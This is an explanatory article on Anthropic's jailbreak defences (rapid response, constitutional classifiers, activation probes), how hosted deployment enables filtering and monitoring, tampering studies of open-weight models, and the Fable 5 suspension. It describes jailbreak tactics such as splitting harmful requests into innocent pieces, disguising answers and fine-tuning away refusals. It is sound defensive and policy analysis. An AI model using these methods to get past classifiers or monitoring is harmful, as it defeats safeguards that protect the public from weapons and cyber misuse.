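# Alwin Peng's jailbreak defences and the debate over classifier safeguards and open-weight models

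## Alwin Peng's research on rapid response and constitutional classifiers

Alwin Peng is a researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, and works on defences against people who try to use such models to cause serious harm. Peng began this work as a fellow of MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, and was first author on the resulting paper in 2024. In 2025 Anthropic listed Peng as a member of its new Safeguards Research Team. Peng has since co-authored the company's papers about constitutional classifiers, usually as one of many authors.

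Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, such as for help with a nerve agent, but this training is imperfect. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, for instance by presenting the request as a role-play. Many jailbreaks work on one question and fail on the next. Anthropic's researchers set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which reliably draw detailed harmful answers to most questions in a domain, such as chemical weapons. They reason that a novice who wants to build a weapon needs help with many steps and cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is of little use. The distinction also has political consequences. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that a jailbreak led the US government to order the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and that Anthropic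 classed this jailbreak as narrow and non-universal.

A safety classifier is a smaller model or detector that reads a conversation and blocks it if it looks harmful, which adds a layer of protection to the model's own training. It can fail by letting a jailbreak through or by blocking a harmless request, which is a false positive. Researchers measure the first kind of failure by the attack success rate, the share of jailbreak attempts that produce a harmful answer. A filter that blocked everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so this rate and the false positive rate should be considered together.

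These filters run on the provider's servers. Anthropic offers its models only through such servers (API-controlled deployment), so every request passes through any checks the company has installed. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, and run and alter the model on their own machines, with or without a filter.

### Rapid response

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) noted in *Rapid Response* that attackers had publicly broken even the best defences for language models within hours of release. In computer vision, where the same problem is older, a decade of work and thousands of papers had brought little progress. They therefore proposed repairing a filter quickly whenever it fails, instead of looking for one that never fails.

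The procedure begins when the provider catches one successful attack. Peng and his co-authors assume that a slower check, perhaps a human reviewer, can recognise a harmful answer after the model has sent it. In a step they call jailbreak proliferation, a language model then summarises the trick in the captured prompt and writes new prompts that apply it to other harmful requests, up to 1,000 for each attack strategy. The provider retrains the input filter on the captured attack, the variants and harmless queries. It sets the blocking threshold so that the filter refuses about as many harmless requests as before, then puts the new filter into service.

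To test the idea, the authors built a benchmark, RapidResponseBench, from six published attack strategies. Each strategy comes in one version that the defence may learn from and an altered version that it never sees, which stands in for an attacker who adapts. The attacks ran against three target models, GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B, all behind the same input filter. The authors compared five defences:

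- retraining the filter, as above;
- text-matching rules that a language model writes and refines;
- a simple statistical classifier that works on numerical summaries of prompts;
- placing the five most similar known attacks in front of the filter each time it judges a new prompt;
- adding a protective instruction to the end of the user's prompt.

Retraining the filter worked best. After one example of each attack strategy, it cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on the attack types it had seen and 93.6% on unseen variants. The text-matching rules also did well on familiar attacks, but they lost far more of their effectiveness than the filter did on unseen variants.

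Most of the benefit came from the number of generated variants. The retrained filter let through about 12% of attacks across the two test sets combined without any variants, and about 1.3% with the full 1,000 per strategy. Using a more capable model to write the variants helped less. Switching from the weakest model to the strongest lowered the attack success rate by roughly 40%, but the rate did not fall steadily as the models became more capable.

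Of the two headline factors, 15 is probably the better guide to practice, since an attacker who is blocked will change something. But that figure was measured on variants of strategies the defence had already been exposed to. Rapid response offers no protection against an entirely new strategy until somebody catches an example. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the method to suit harms that take a long series of exchanges better than harms that a single answer could cause. They also note that the filter may block more harmless queries than the tests suggested, because the harmless queries used in training and testing both came from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations.

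According to *Rapid Poison*, a later paper on the method's security, rapid response is now used in production systems, including the safeguards Anthropic applies under its stricter "ASL-3" safety standard.

### The first constitutional classifiers

Rapid response repairs a filter, so a provider still needs a good filter to begin with. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds one. Peng is eighth of more than forty authors and is listed in the contributions section among those who led the training of the classifiers and the experiments on them.

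The constitution in the title is a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a public account of the same work, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The researchers give the list to a language model without safety training, which writes thousands of questions in each category, along with harmless and harmful answers. Other programs then translate and paraphrase these texts or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another automated process generates new attacks. This produces a large labelled data set without requiring dangerous conversations from real users. If a new danger appears, the researchers can edit the list and generate the data again. The permitted content on the list matters as much as the forbidden content because it teaches the classifier that high-school chemistry is acceptable.

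The researchers train two filters on these data. The input filter checks the user's prompt. The output filter runs while the model is writing, and after every token (a word or a piece of one) it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. This is difficult because the label in the training data applies to the whole answer, while the filter has only the beginning. Training therefore adds up the prediction error at every position, so that the filter learns to recognise harmful answers early. As training goes on, it gradually replaces the score at each position with the highest score so far. This matches how the filter is used, since a provider cannot take back a decision to stop.

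Anthropic tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the faults they find. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would draw answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it, and Sharma and colleagues' best estimate is 4,720. None of the 113 reports contained a jailbreak that drew all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. When answers had to be fully detailed to count, the most successful participant got answers to six of the ten questions across all attempts.

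That is a strong result, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, and no company could sell such a product. People more often quote the figures for a later, much less strict version, which covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests, that version refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, against 14% for the same model without classifiers. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%. The refusal figure is imprecise because it comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations and represents only about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic reported that the increase was not statistically significant.

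So the hours of human attack and the low refusal rate come from two different systems, and the paper contains no human test of the practical one. A public challenge in February 2025 partly filled the gap. Over seven days, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get a Claude model protected by the classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The defence held for five days. Four participants then cleared all eight levels, and Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and that another was a borderline case. The challenge was easier for attackers than real life would be. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, while someone trying to make a weapon could find out only by trying the recipe. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have used rapid response to fix the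 weaknesses.

### The 2026 version

Further testing revealed two weaknesses in the design. An attacker could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to put together, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked innocent to anyone who had not read the question. Both attacks work because separate filters check the question and the answer. Such attacks also make the model less capable. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. The difference worried them because it suggests that a patient attacker could find an attack that reduces accuracy less.

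Their remedy was an exchange classifier, a single filter that judges the answer together with the question as the model writes the answer. Peng, the paper's fifth author, helped with this part in particular. To compare the exchange classifier with the older design, the team counted serious failures, meaning attacks that obtained reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. The older design had 13 in 695,000 queries and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, roughly half the rate.

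These counts are too small to prove much. If the two systems were equally likely to fail and 15 failures fell at random among all 921,000 queries, two or fewer would land in the exchange classifier's share about one time in four. The queries are also not independent, because one skilled person can produce several failures. The time attackers needed also favours the exchange classifier. Four universal jailbreaks against the old design took an average of 27 hours each by the finders' own estimates, while the only one against the exchange classifier took 100, but this compares four cases with one. The counts are consistent with an improvement, but the better argument for the new design is that it removes a known blind spot.

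The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair of filters. To bring the cost down, the researchers arranged two classifiers in a cascade. A cheap one checks every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate and more expensive one, which makes the decision. A false alarm at the first stage costs a little computation and the user never notices it, so the first stage can afford to be jumpy. The cost per exchange is

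cost of first stage + (share escalated × cost of second stage).

In the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. Together, the two stages therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 × 1, or about 0.43, of the compute needed to run the second stage on all traffic. The first stage accounted for more than three quarters of that total, which made it the obvious place to look for further reductions.

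Peng had already worked on a first stage that needed less computation. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 post on Anthropic's research blog by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, examined whether a filter could reuse calculations that the main model makes anyway. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers at every step, called its internal activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the text is harmful. Such probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, with almost no extra computation. Using one as the first stage of a cascade cut the computation needed for filtering more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. The researchers cautioned that nobody had yet attacked the probes directly, and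 that the jailbreaks in their test set came from people trying to beat a different system.

The probes in the post judged only prompts, but those in the 2026 paper had to follow an answer as it appeared. Labels that apply to a whole exchange were again a problem, because a harmful answer may open with a harmless paragraph, which a probe should not learn to treat as dangerous. In training, the researchers averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word could not stop an answer. They also gave each position t a weight proportional to exp(z_t/τ), where z_t is the averaged score and τ is a constant that sets how strongly the weighting favours high scores. Positions with low scores then count for almost nothing, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation counts heavily. With both changes, and with activations from every layer of the model, the probe had an attack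 success rate of about 1.4% on some 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming (authorised attempts to break a system). It also tended to make different mistakes from the separate classifiers, so combining the two worked better than using either alone.

In the final system, a probe checks all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. The system then decides using a weighted sum of the two scores, 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. Anthropic puts the added computation at roughly 1% for one of its larger models. The researchers ran the system silently on real Claude traffic for a month, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Testers then made about 198,000 attempts to break it over about 1,700 hours, and found one serious failure and no universal jailbreak. The table below gives the figures from Cunningham and colleagues for all four designs.

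| Design | Cost (older design = 100) | Serious failures | Red-team queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probes | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and hard to dispute. The improvement in refusals is smaller than Anthropic's publicity suggests. Anthropic advertised an 87% drop, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. But when the researchers rebuilt the older design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the like-for-like drop is nearer a third. Two of the intermediate designs also refused less than the final one. On robustness, one failure in 198,000 attempts is the lowest rate of any design, but one more failure would have doubled it.

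No one in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that made the two-stage cascade without probes answer all eight questions in full detail. However, a footnote in the paper adds that expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and considerable effort. The failure of bounty participants to find a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence about what a well-equipped team could do, including against the final system. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic acknowledged that government testers had developed a universal jailbreak its usual detection methods missed, and that it had reworked its safeguards in response. In February 2026 UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, announced what it believed to be the first fully automated attack to succeed against constitutional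 classifiers.

In *Trojan-Speak* (2026), Peng and four co-authors also examined the limits of these defences against users who can fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) through the provider's service. They concluded that classifiers which read only the text are not enough against such users, and that probes on the model's activations make the defence substantially stronger.

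## What the defences need from the provider, and what changes when weights are released

Customers reach Claude through servers that Anthropic or a partner cloud company runs, and the defences described above depend on this. Whoever runs the servers can filter every request, cut off an answer, keep records, change the filter and act against people who misuse the model. When people run a model on their own hardware, they have those powers instead.

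### What the provider controls

A customer of a hosted model cannot skip the filter, because the provider decides which programs a prompt passes through, whereas someone running the model on a private machine makes that choice themselves. The developer can include a filter with the download, but it is a separate program, and a person who wants help with a nerve agent will not run it. The activation probes in Anthropic's 2026 system would be no harder to avoid, even though they use the model's internal calculations, because a probe only produces a score. Other software has to compare the score with a threshold and block the answer, and the user controls that software too.

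A provider can stop an answer midway because the text reaches the customer a piece at a time. It loses this ability when someone runs the model locally and gets every word as the model produces it. The loss is serious because a filter that sees only the question can miss a request disguised as something harmless.

Providers need to keep records because some attacks can be detected only by looking across several requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives examples such as attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works, and espionage or extortion campaigns spread over many requests. Since 9 June 2026, the company has therefore kept prompts and answers for its most capable models, the Mythos class, for 30 days. Its staff cannot normally read them, but a small set of approved reviewers can in certain cases, such as when an automated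 system flags a conversation. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Someone who runs a model privately may also keep logs, but has no reason to send them to the developer.

When a provider retrains its filter, the new version screens every customer's next request. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a repaired version too, but people who have downloaded the old one can keep it. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) says the developer has less ability to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards once the files are widely distributed. The developer can still update safeguards for the many ordinary users who will install the new version, but the main worry is people who want to misuse the model, and they have the most reason to keep the old one.

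A provider can also suspend an account, or pass a suspicious request to a weaker model with less dangerous knowledge. Suspension is probably the least reliable of these powers, even at a closed lab, because a banned customer can try to open another account, but it does make testing jailbreaks risky. Someone with a private copy of the weights has no account to lose and can try thousands of prompts without anyone noticing.

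### The conditions for rapid response

In the fourth section of their paper, Peng and colleagues discuss whether rapid response would reduce real misuse. They say that, besides a good method for retraining the filter, rapid response needs timely detection, timely action and little damage from each failure.

The provider has to detect a new jailbreak before criminals can exploit it. "Rapid Response" recommends bug bounties, encouraging outsiders to report what they find, and monitoring. According to the paper, monitoring should work best if most people who discover jailbreaks mean no harm and use much the same tricks as malicious users. After an open release, the developer cannot see what happens on private machines, but researchers still send in reports and hobbyists still post their jailbreaks in public.

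The second condition is that the company can act on what it learns. Peng and colleagues call for clear procedures and largely automatic systems to build, test and install a new filter. After an open release, the developer can't block a jailbreak on copies outside its control, even if it knows exactly how the jailbreak works.

The effect of releasing the weights is harder to judge for low-stakes failures. Besides the number of exchanges an attacker needs, Peng and his coauthors consider whether people tend to try a jailbreak on something minor, such as getting the model to swear, before they use it for something dangerous, which would give the provider an early look at it. Publishing the weights does not change how much harm a single answer can do, but a provider can tolerate a small failure only because a repair will follow. Without a repair, a jailbreak that works for the first step of a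 weapons project will also work for all the later steps. Rapid response should help a hosted model most against long projects, so its absence does the most harm there.

### Hosted open models and unguarded copies

The defences can also protect open-weight models. Two of the three models that Peng and colleagues protected in their tests, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B, are open-weight. So are Llama Guard 2, the filter they retrained, and the larger Llama model that wrote the variants of each attack. The team also published its code. A company that hosts an open-weight model on its own servers could build the whole defence from parts anyone can download, and it would have the same powers over its customers as Anthropic has over its own.

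An attacker can choose where to run an open-weight model. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, tested one such model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on Moonshot's own service with the provider's filter on and on another company's servers with no such filter. The model also reasoned before answering in only one set-up, so the comparison cannot isolate the filter's effect. But anyone turned away by Moonshot's service could have used the other company's.

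Hosts have more influence over the use of large open-weight models than small ones. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, the file is about 1.5 terabytes, far more than the graphics card in a home computer can hold. Most people who use the largest open-weight models must therefore go through a host, and hosts could install filters. An attacker with some money can avoid those filters by renting servers and running a private copy. The smaller models in the rapid response tests run on ordinary hardware, so people can use them without a host.

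A provider that hosts its own model may still defend it poorly. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro, running on DeepSeek's own service, refused every direct harmful request but complied with 98% to 100% of them under attack, even when the jailbreak was already public for an earlier model. Rapid response should prevent this sort of failure, since the company had an example to learn from.

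Closed models also vary in how hard they are to jailbreak. FAR.AI, the non-profit security research group that ran the DeepSeek test, also estimated the cost of jailbreaking four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak below about $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost far less to jailbreak.

Theft of the weights would remove the provider's control over the stolen copy, just as an open release does. A thief who copied Claude's weights could run the model without a filter, a record or an account, and Anthropic could not recall the copy. The main difference is that a thief may keep the file secret, while an open release gives it to everybody. Any claim about what classifiers achieve at a closed lab therefore depends on the lab keeping its weights secure.

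### Customers who forbid data retention

A closed lab can also agree to give up part of its control. Many regulated businesses want "zero data retention". Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that under this arrangement the provider analyses prompts and answers and then discards them. The filters still work, and Anthropic keeps the classifiers' results so that it can enforce its rules, but it can't compare one request with another because it no longer has the conversations.

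*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations, drawn from Anthropic's threat report of September 2026. An AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords and other credentials from one session to the next. Each request in such an operation may look harmless on its own.

Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it opened as a public beta in November 2026. The customer stores its prompts and responses in its own cloud account and encrypts them with its own keys. Automated systems scan them for patterns across requests. When they find one, they create a report called a safety case, which contains no prompts or responses, for the customer's security team to investigate. Nobody at Anthropic or the cloud company can read the conversations. On Amazon Bedrock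 and in Google's managed version, the cloud company runs the safeguards itself and the data never leave its systems.

This restores much of the monitoring, but according to Pogorelec, Anthropic does not use the information from these customers to train its models or classifiers. A new jailbreak in their traffic may therefore trigger an alert for one company while the filter stays the same for everyone else, unless the customer chooses to report it.

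The arrangement also relies on the customer to act against misuse. That makes sense when the culprit is a rogue employee or an AI agent that has exceeded its instructions, but much less sense when it is the customer. Anthropic offers the service only to organisations it considers eligible, which presumably excludes most customers who would misuse it. Eligible customers' requests still pass through filters that the provider can update, which no developer can arrange for a downloaded copy of a model.

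### What open-weight developers can do

Refusal training is the one common safeguard that stays with every copy of a model, because it is part of the weights. Its record against determined users is poor. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that Kimi K3's safeguards allowed the model to help develop software exploits. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests but with up to 99.4% once its safeguards were bypassed.

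People who hold a model's weights don't need jailbreaks, because they can retrain the model to stop refusing. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how well open-weight models resist such tampering. The team, led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, tested 21 models against nine attacks, nearly all of which involved further training, and tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. A grader scored responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. The researchers excluded altered models that lost more than 10% of their score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, to avoid counting broken models as dangerous.

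All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Further training on harmless data also raised the scores, so a business that adapts a model for honest purposes can weaken its safeguards by accident.

Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against tampering. The most resistant lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any attack it scored only about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the ordinary model. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven published defences themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Some helped against a deliberately weakened attack that used few training steps and little harmful data. One of them, after tuning, cut the harm score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences may stop a careless attacker, but an attacker can also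 train for longer.

The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* makes the sample sound more impressive than it was. None of the 21 models has more than 8 billion parameters, and several are variants of one another, though early tests on two larger models, with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, produced similar scores of 0.86 to 0.93. A high score does not show that an answer would work in a laboratory, and a small model may know too little chemistry to help anyone. The study is strong evidence that people can remove refusal training, but much weaker evidence about how much harm would follow. Sirisha Rambhatla, one of its senior authors, said that the weaknesses may not be unique to open models, which she called essential to research and accountability.

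Developers can also publish a companion filter, as Meta did with Llama Guard 2. This helps an honest business stop its customers from misusing a chatbot, but it cannot stop misuse by someone who controls the machine. Hossain and colleagues similarly argue that defences that someone must apply during or after retraining require central control, which the developer of an open-weight model has given up.

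Removing dangerous material from the training data has a different appeal, because a user cannot switch off a gap in a model's knowledge. Moonshot AI tried a version of this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company described the model as Kimi K3 with a great deal of additional training and promised to release the full weights by 4 November. According to AsiaOne, the company removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and from the practice environments where the model learned by trial and error, but kept general coding skills.

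On Moonshot's in-house test of finding and exploiting software flaws, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81.0% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives Moonshot's figures for two other open models, 33.3% for the original Kimi K3 and 85.7% for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the new model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it still solved more than twice as many as the original Kimi K3. They removed fewer than 10 of the roughly 57 percentage points it would otherwise have gained over that model.

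Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own figures it succeeded, since DeepSeek's open model scored higher. But a developer that promises only to stay behind the leader can release a stronger model each time the leader improves. A stricter limit on cyber capability would also make the model less useful to software owners, who need the same skills as attackers to find flaws. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect and secure older systems that get little attention.

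It is unclear whether retraining would restore what Moonshot removed. Neither AsiaOne nor Constantin reports a test of it, and Hossain and colleagues studied only refusals, not models that are protected by a lack of knowledge. A capable attacker could probably recover much of the lost ability, since the gap is small and the model kept the coding skills that hacking builds on. But training a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters takes expensive hardware and suitable practice tasks, so it is much harder than switching off a filter. Removing the data may therefore hold back people with little money or skill, unless someone better equipped retrains the model and shares the result.

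## The case that safeguards at closed labs reduce catastrophic misuse

People who defend the filters at closed labs argue that a filter can let some harmful answers through and still stop most people who want to make a weapon. Sharma and colleagues made this argument in the 2025 paper on constitutional classifiers, and Anthropic has since built much of its policy on weapons misuse around it.

### The argument about universal jailbreaks

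Sharma and colleagues believe a language model significantly helps a non-expert make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon only if its answers are reliable, cover the vast majority of the questions that come up, and are detailed and specific, because general knowledge is not enough to complete a technical procedure. A universal jailbreak meets all three conditions, since it in effect removes the model's safeguards, while a narrow one leaves the novice without help at the next step. So a provider that makes universal jailbreaks rare and hard to develop removes most of the danger, even if narrow ones remain common.

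The paper illustrates this with a simple model in which making a weapon takes N sequential steps. It assumes, based on the most successful participant in the bug bounty, that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and a 40% chance of getting a partial one. The paper concludes that the safeguards could cut uplift by several orders of magnitude when a process has many steps. In a cruder version, where only a detailed answer gets the attacker past a step, the chance of finishing is 0.6^N, which is about 0.6% for ten steps and 0.004% for twenty.

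Sharma and colleagues call the model illustrative. It assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, but a jailbreak that works on one step probably works on similar ones. Attackers can also try again or look up a missing step elsewhere. Someone who can already manage eight of the ten steps needs only two answers, and the same formula then gives a 36% chance of success.

Someone trying to build a weapon can copy a universal jailbreak that someone else has published, and Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) treats such published jailbreaks as the most important threat. When the company first committed to these safeguards, universal jailbreaks were easy for almost anyone to find and use. Anthropic tries to limit the supply by paying up to $26,000 for a report of a universal jailbreak, hiring firms to watch public forums and black markets, and adjusting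 its classifiers, which it says it can often do within one to ten days. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) cites the rapid response paper by Peng and colleagues as an important reason to believe such quick repairs are feasible.

### How well the premises hold

The claim that novices need sustained help rests on expert judgement. After consulting the accounting firm Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and others, Anthropic concluded that making these weapons takes a lot of knowledge and skill, and that attempts often fail. It expects an attacker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning because Anthropic withholds its detailed threat models to avoid helping attackers. The company also concedes that a novice might quickly get a good plan from the model and then carry it out alone, but it provisionally left that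 possibility out of its main analysis.

*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of over 100 national security specialists by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. The specialists said the main threat from AI was that it lowers the barrier for less skilled people and states. This supports aiming safeguards at novices, though it is again opinion rather than measurement.

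The argument applies less well to experts. A trained virologist may need help with only one or two difficult steps and can recognise a wrong answer, so an unreliable jailbreak that covers a few questions may be enough. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its protection is weaker when a little guidance is enough, but judged such threats less likely. More capable models have made that judgement less certain. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user abilities they could not get elsewhere. The company launched it with almost all biology questions blocked, a much broader restriction than the argument about novices would require.

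The evidence is mixed on whether universal jailbreaks take long to develop. The four people who beat every level of Anthropic's 2025 public challenge took an average of 50 hours each. Even after answering seven questions, they needed at least three more hours for the eighth, so their methods did not immediately work on every question. But a skilled team can be much faster. According to Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, cited in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by the Washington think tank CNAS, UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. UK AISI is a government laboratory with unusual expertise, but people don't need that expertise to use a jailbreak someone else has published.

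Nobody has measured how much catastrophic harm the safeguards prevent. Anthropic said in 2025 that it could not quantify the risk using real-world statistics, and set itself the vaguer goal of putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. It also defined harm as what AI adds to the tools attackers had in 2023. By that definition, a filter can count as useful even if a newer open-weight model gives the same help the filter blocks.

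### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 a dispute over one jailbreak tested these ideas in public. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while only selected partners working on cyber defence could use the less restricted Mythos 5.

Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Accounts conflict about what happened next. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A source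 at Anthropic told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and did not provide any details of the threat.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own staff, from using either model. Dawn reported that the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that night.

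The two sides also disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the bypass led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Officials maintained that it unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, Fortune later reported. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions software defenders ask every day.

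Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company says researchers at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

The repair followed the general pattern of rapid response, but Anthropic did not explain how it trained the classifier, so the case tests the general idea rather than the specific method Peng and colleagues published. It also provides little evidence about speed, because the eighteen days between the order and its withdrawal included negotiations with the government, and no attacker could use the model while Anthropic worked on it. The 99% figure applies to only one technique. In the 2024 experiments, retraining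 worked less well on altered versions of an attack, and Anthropic has given no figure for altered versions of this one.

The new classifier used in the repair flags harmless requests more often than before during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say by how much. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the filter still reaches nothing dangerous. It calls this buffer a safety margin, and Fable 5 already had a much larger one than any earlier model. When the new classifier blocks a request, the user gets an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model.

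A provider can later undo some of a filter's effect on harmless requests, as Anthropic did with its tightened biology filter. In August, the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%.

Anthropic also tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried, including Kimi and the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit.

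Supporters of closed deployment can say that in this case the provider withdrew a model from every customer within hours and repaired the flaw before bringing it back, which nobody could have done with downloaded weights. Critics can reply that the new filter inconveniences ordinary programmers in order to withhold something an attacker can download for free.

If Anthropic is right about the bypass, the provider had real control, but using it in this case probably prevented very little harm. The safeguards were more valuable for protecting the abilities that only a Mythos-class model has, which the bypass never reached by Anthropic's account. If the officials are right, the safeguards failed within three days of release, and the ability to switch off the model mattered much more.

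### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry, since every company's safeguards have such weaknesses. Developers and governments had no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks justified action. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from 0, which is informational, to 4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one before. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria:

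- capability gain, or how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models;
- breadth, or how many different offensive tasks it works on;
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can get hold of it.

The assessors add up the scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and assign level 0. Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before it became public in December 2021 would have scored highly. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

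By this test, the Fable 5 bypass would presumably get level 0 if Anthropic's comparisons with other models are right. That result suits the company that proposed the scale, although others can repeat the comparisons. The release of a capable open-weight model can also immediately lower the severity rating of a jailbreak at a closed lab. The test measures added danger better than the fixed 2023 baseline in Anthropic's earlier report, because a filter does little to stop an attacker who has an equally good tool.

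Assessors may raise a jailbreak's level on the scale because of a single output, such as a new critical flaw in widely deployed software, even if the jailbreak is narrow or unreliable. The case for tolerating narrow jailbreaks is therefore weaker in cybersecurity, where a skilled hacker may need only one answer, than in the field for which Sharma and colleagues devised it, where a novice building a weapon may need dozens.

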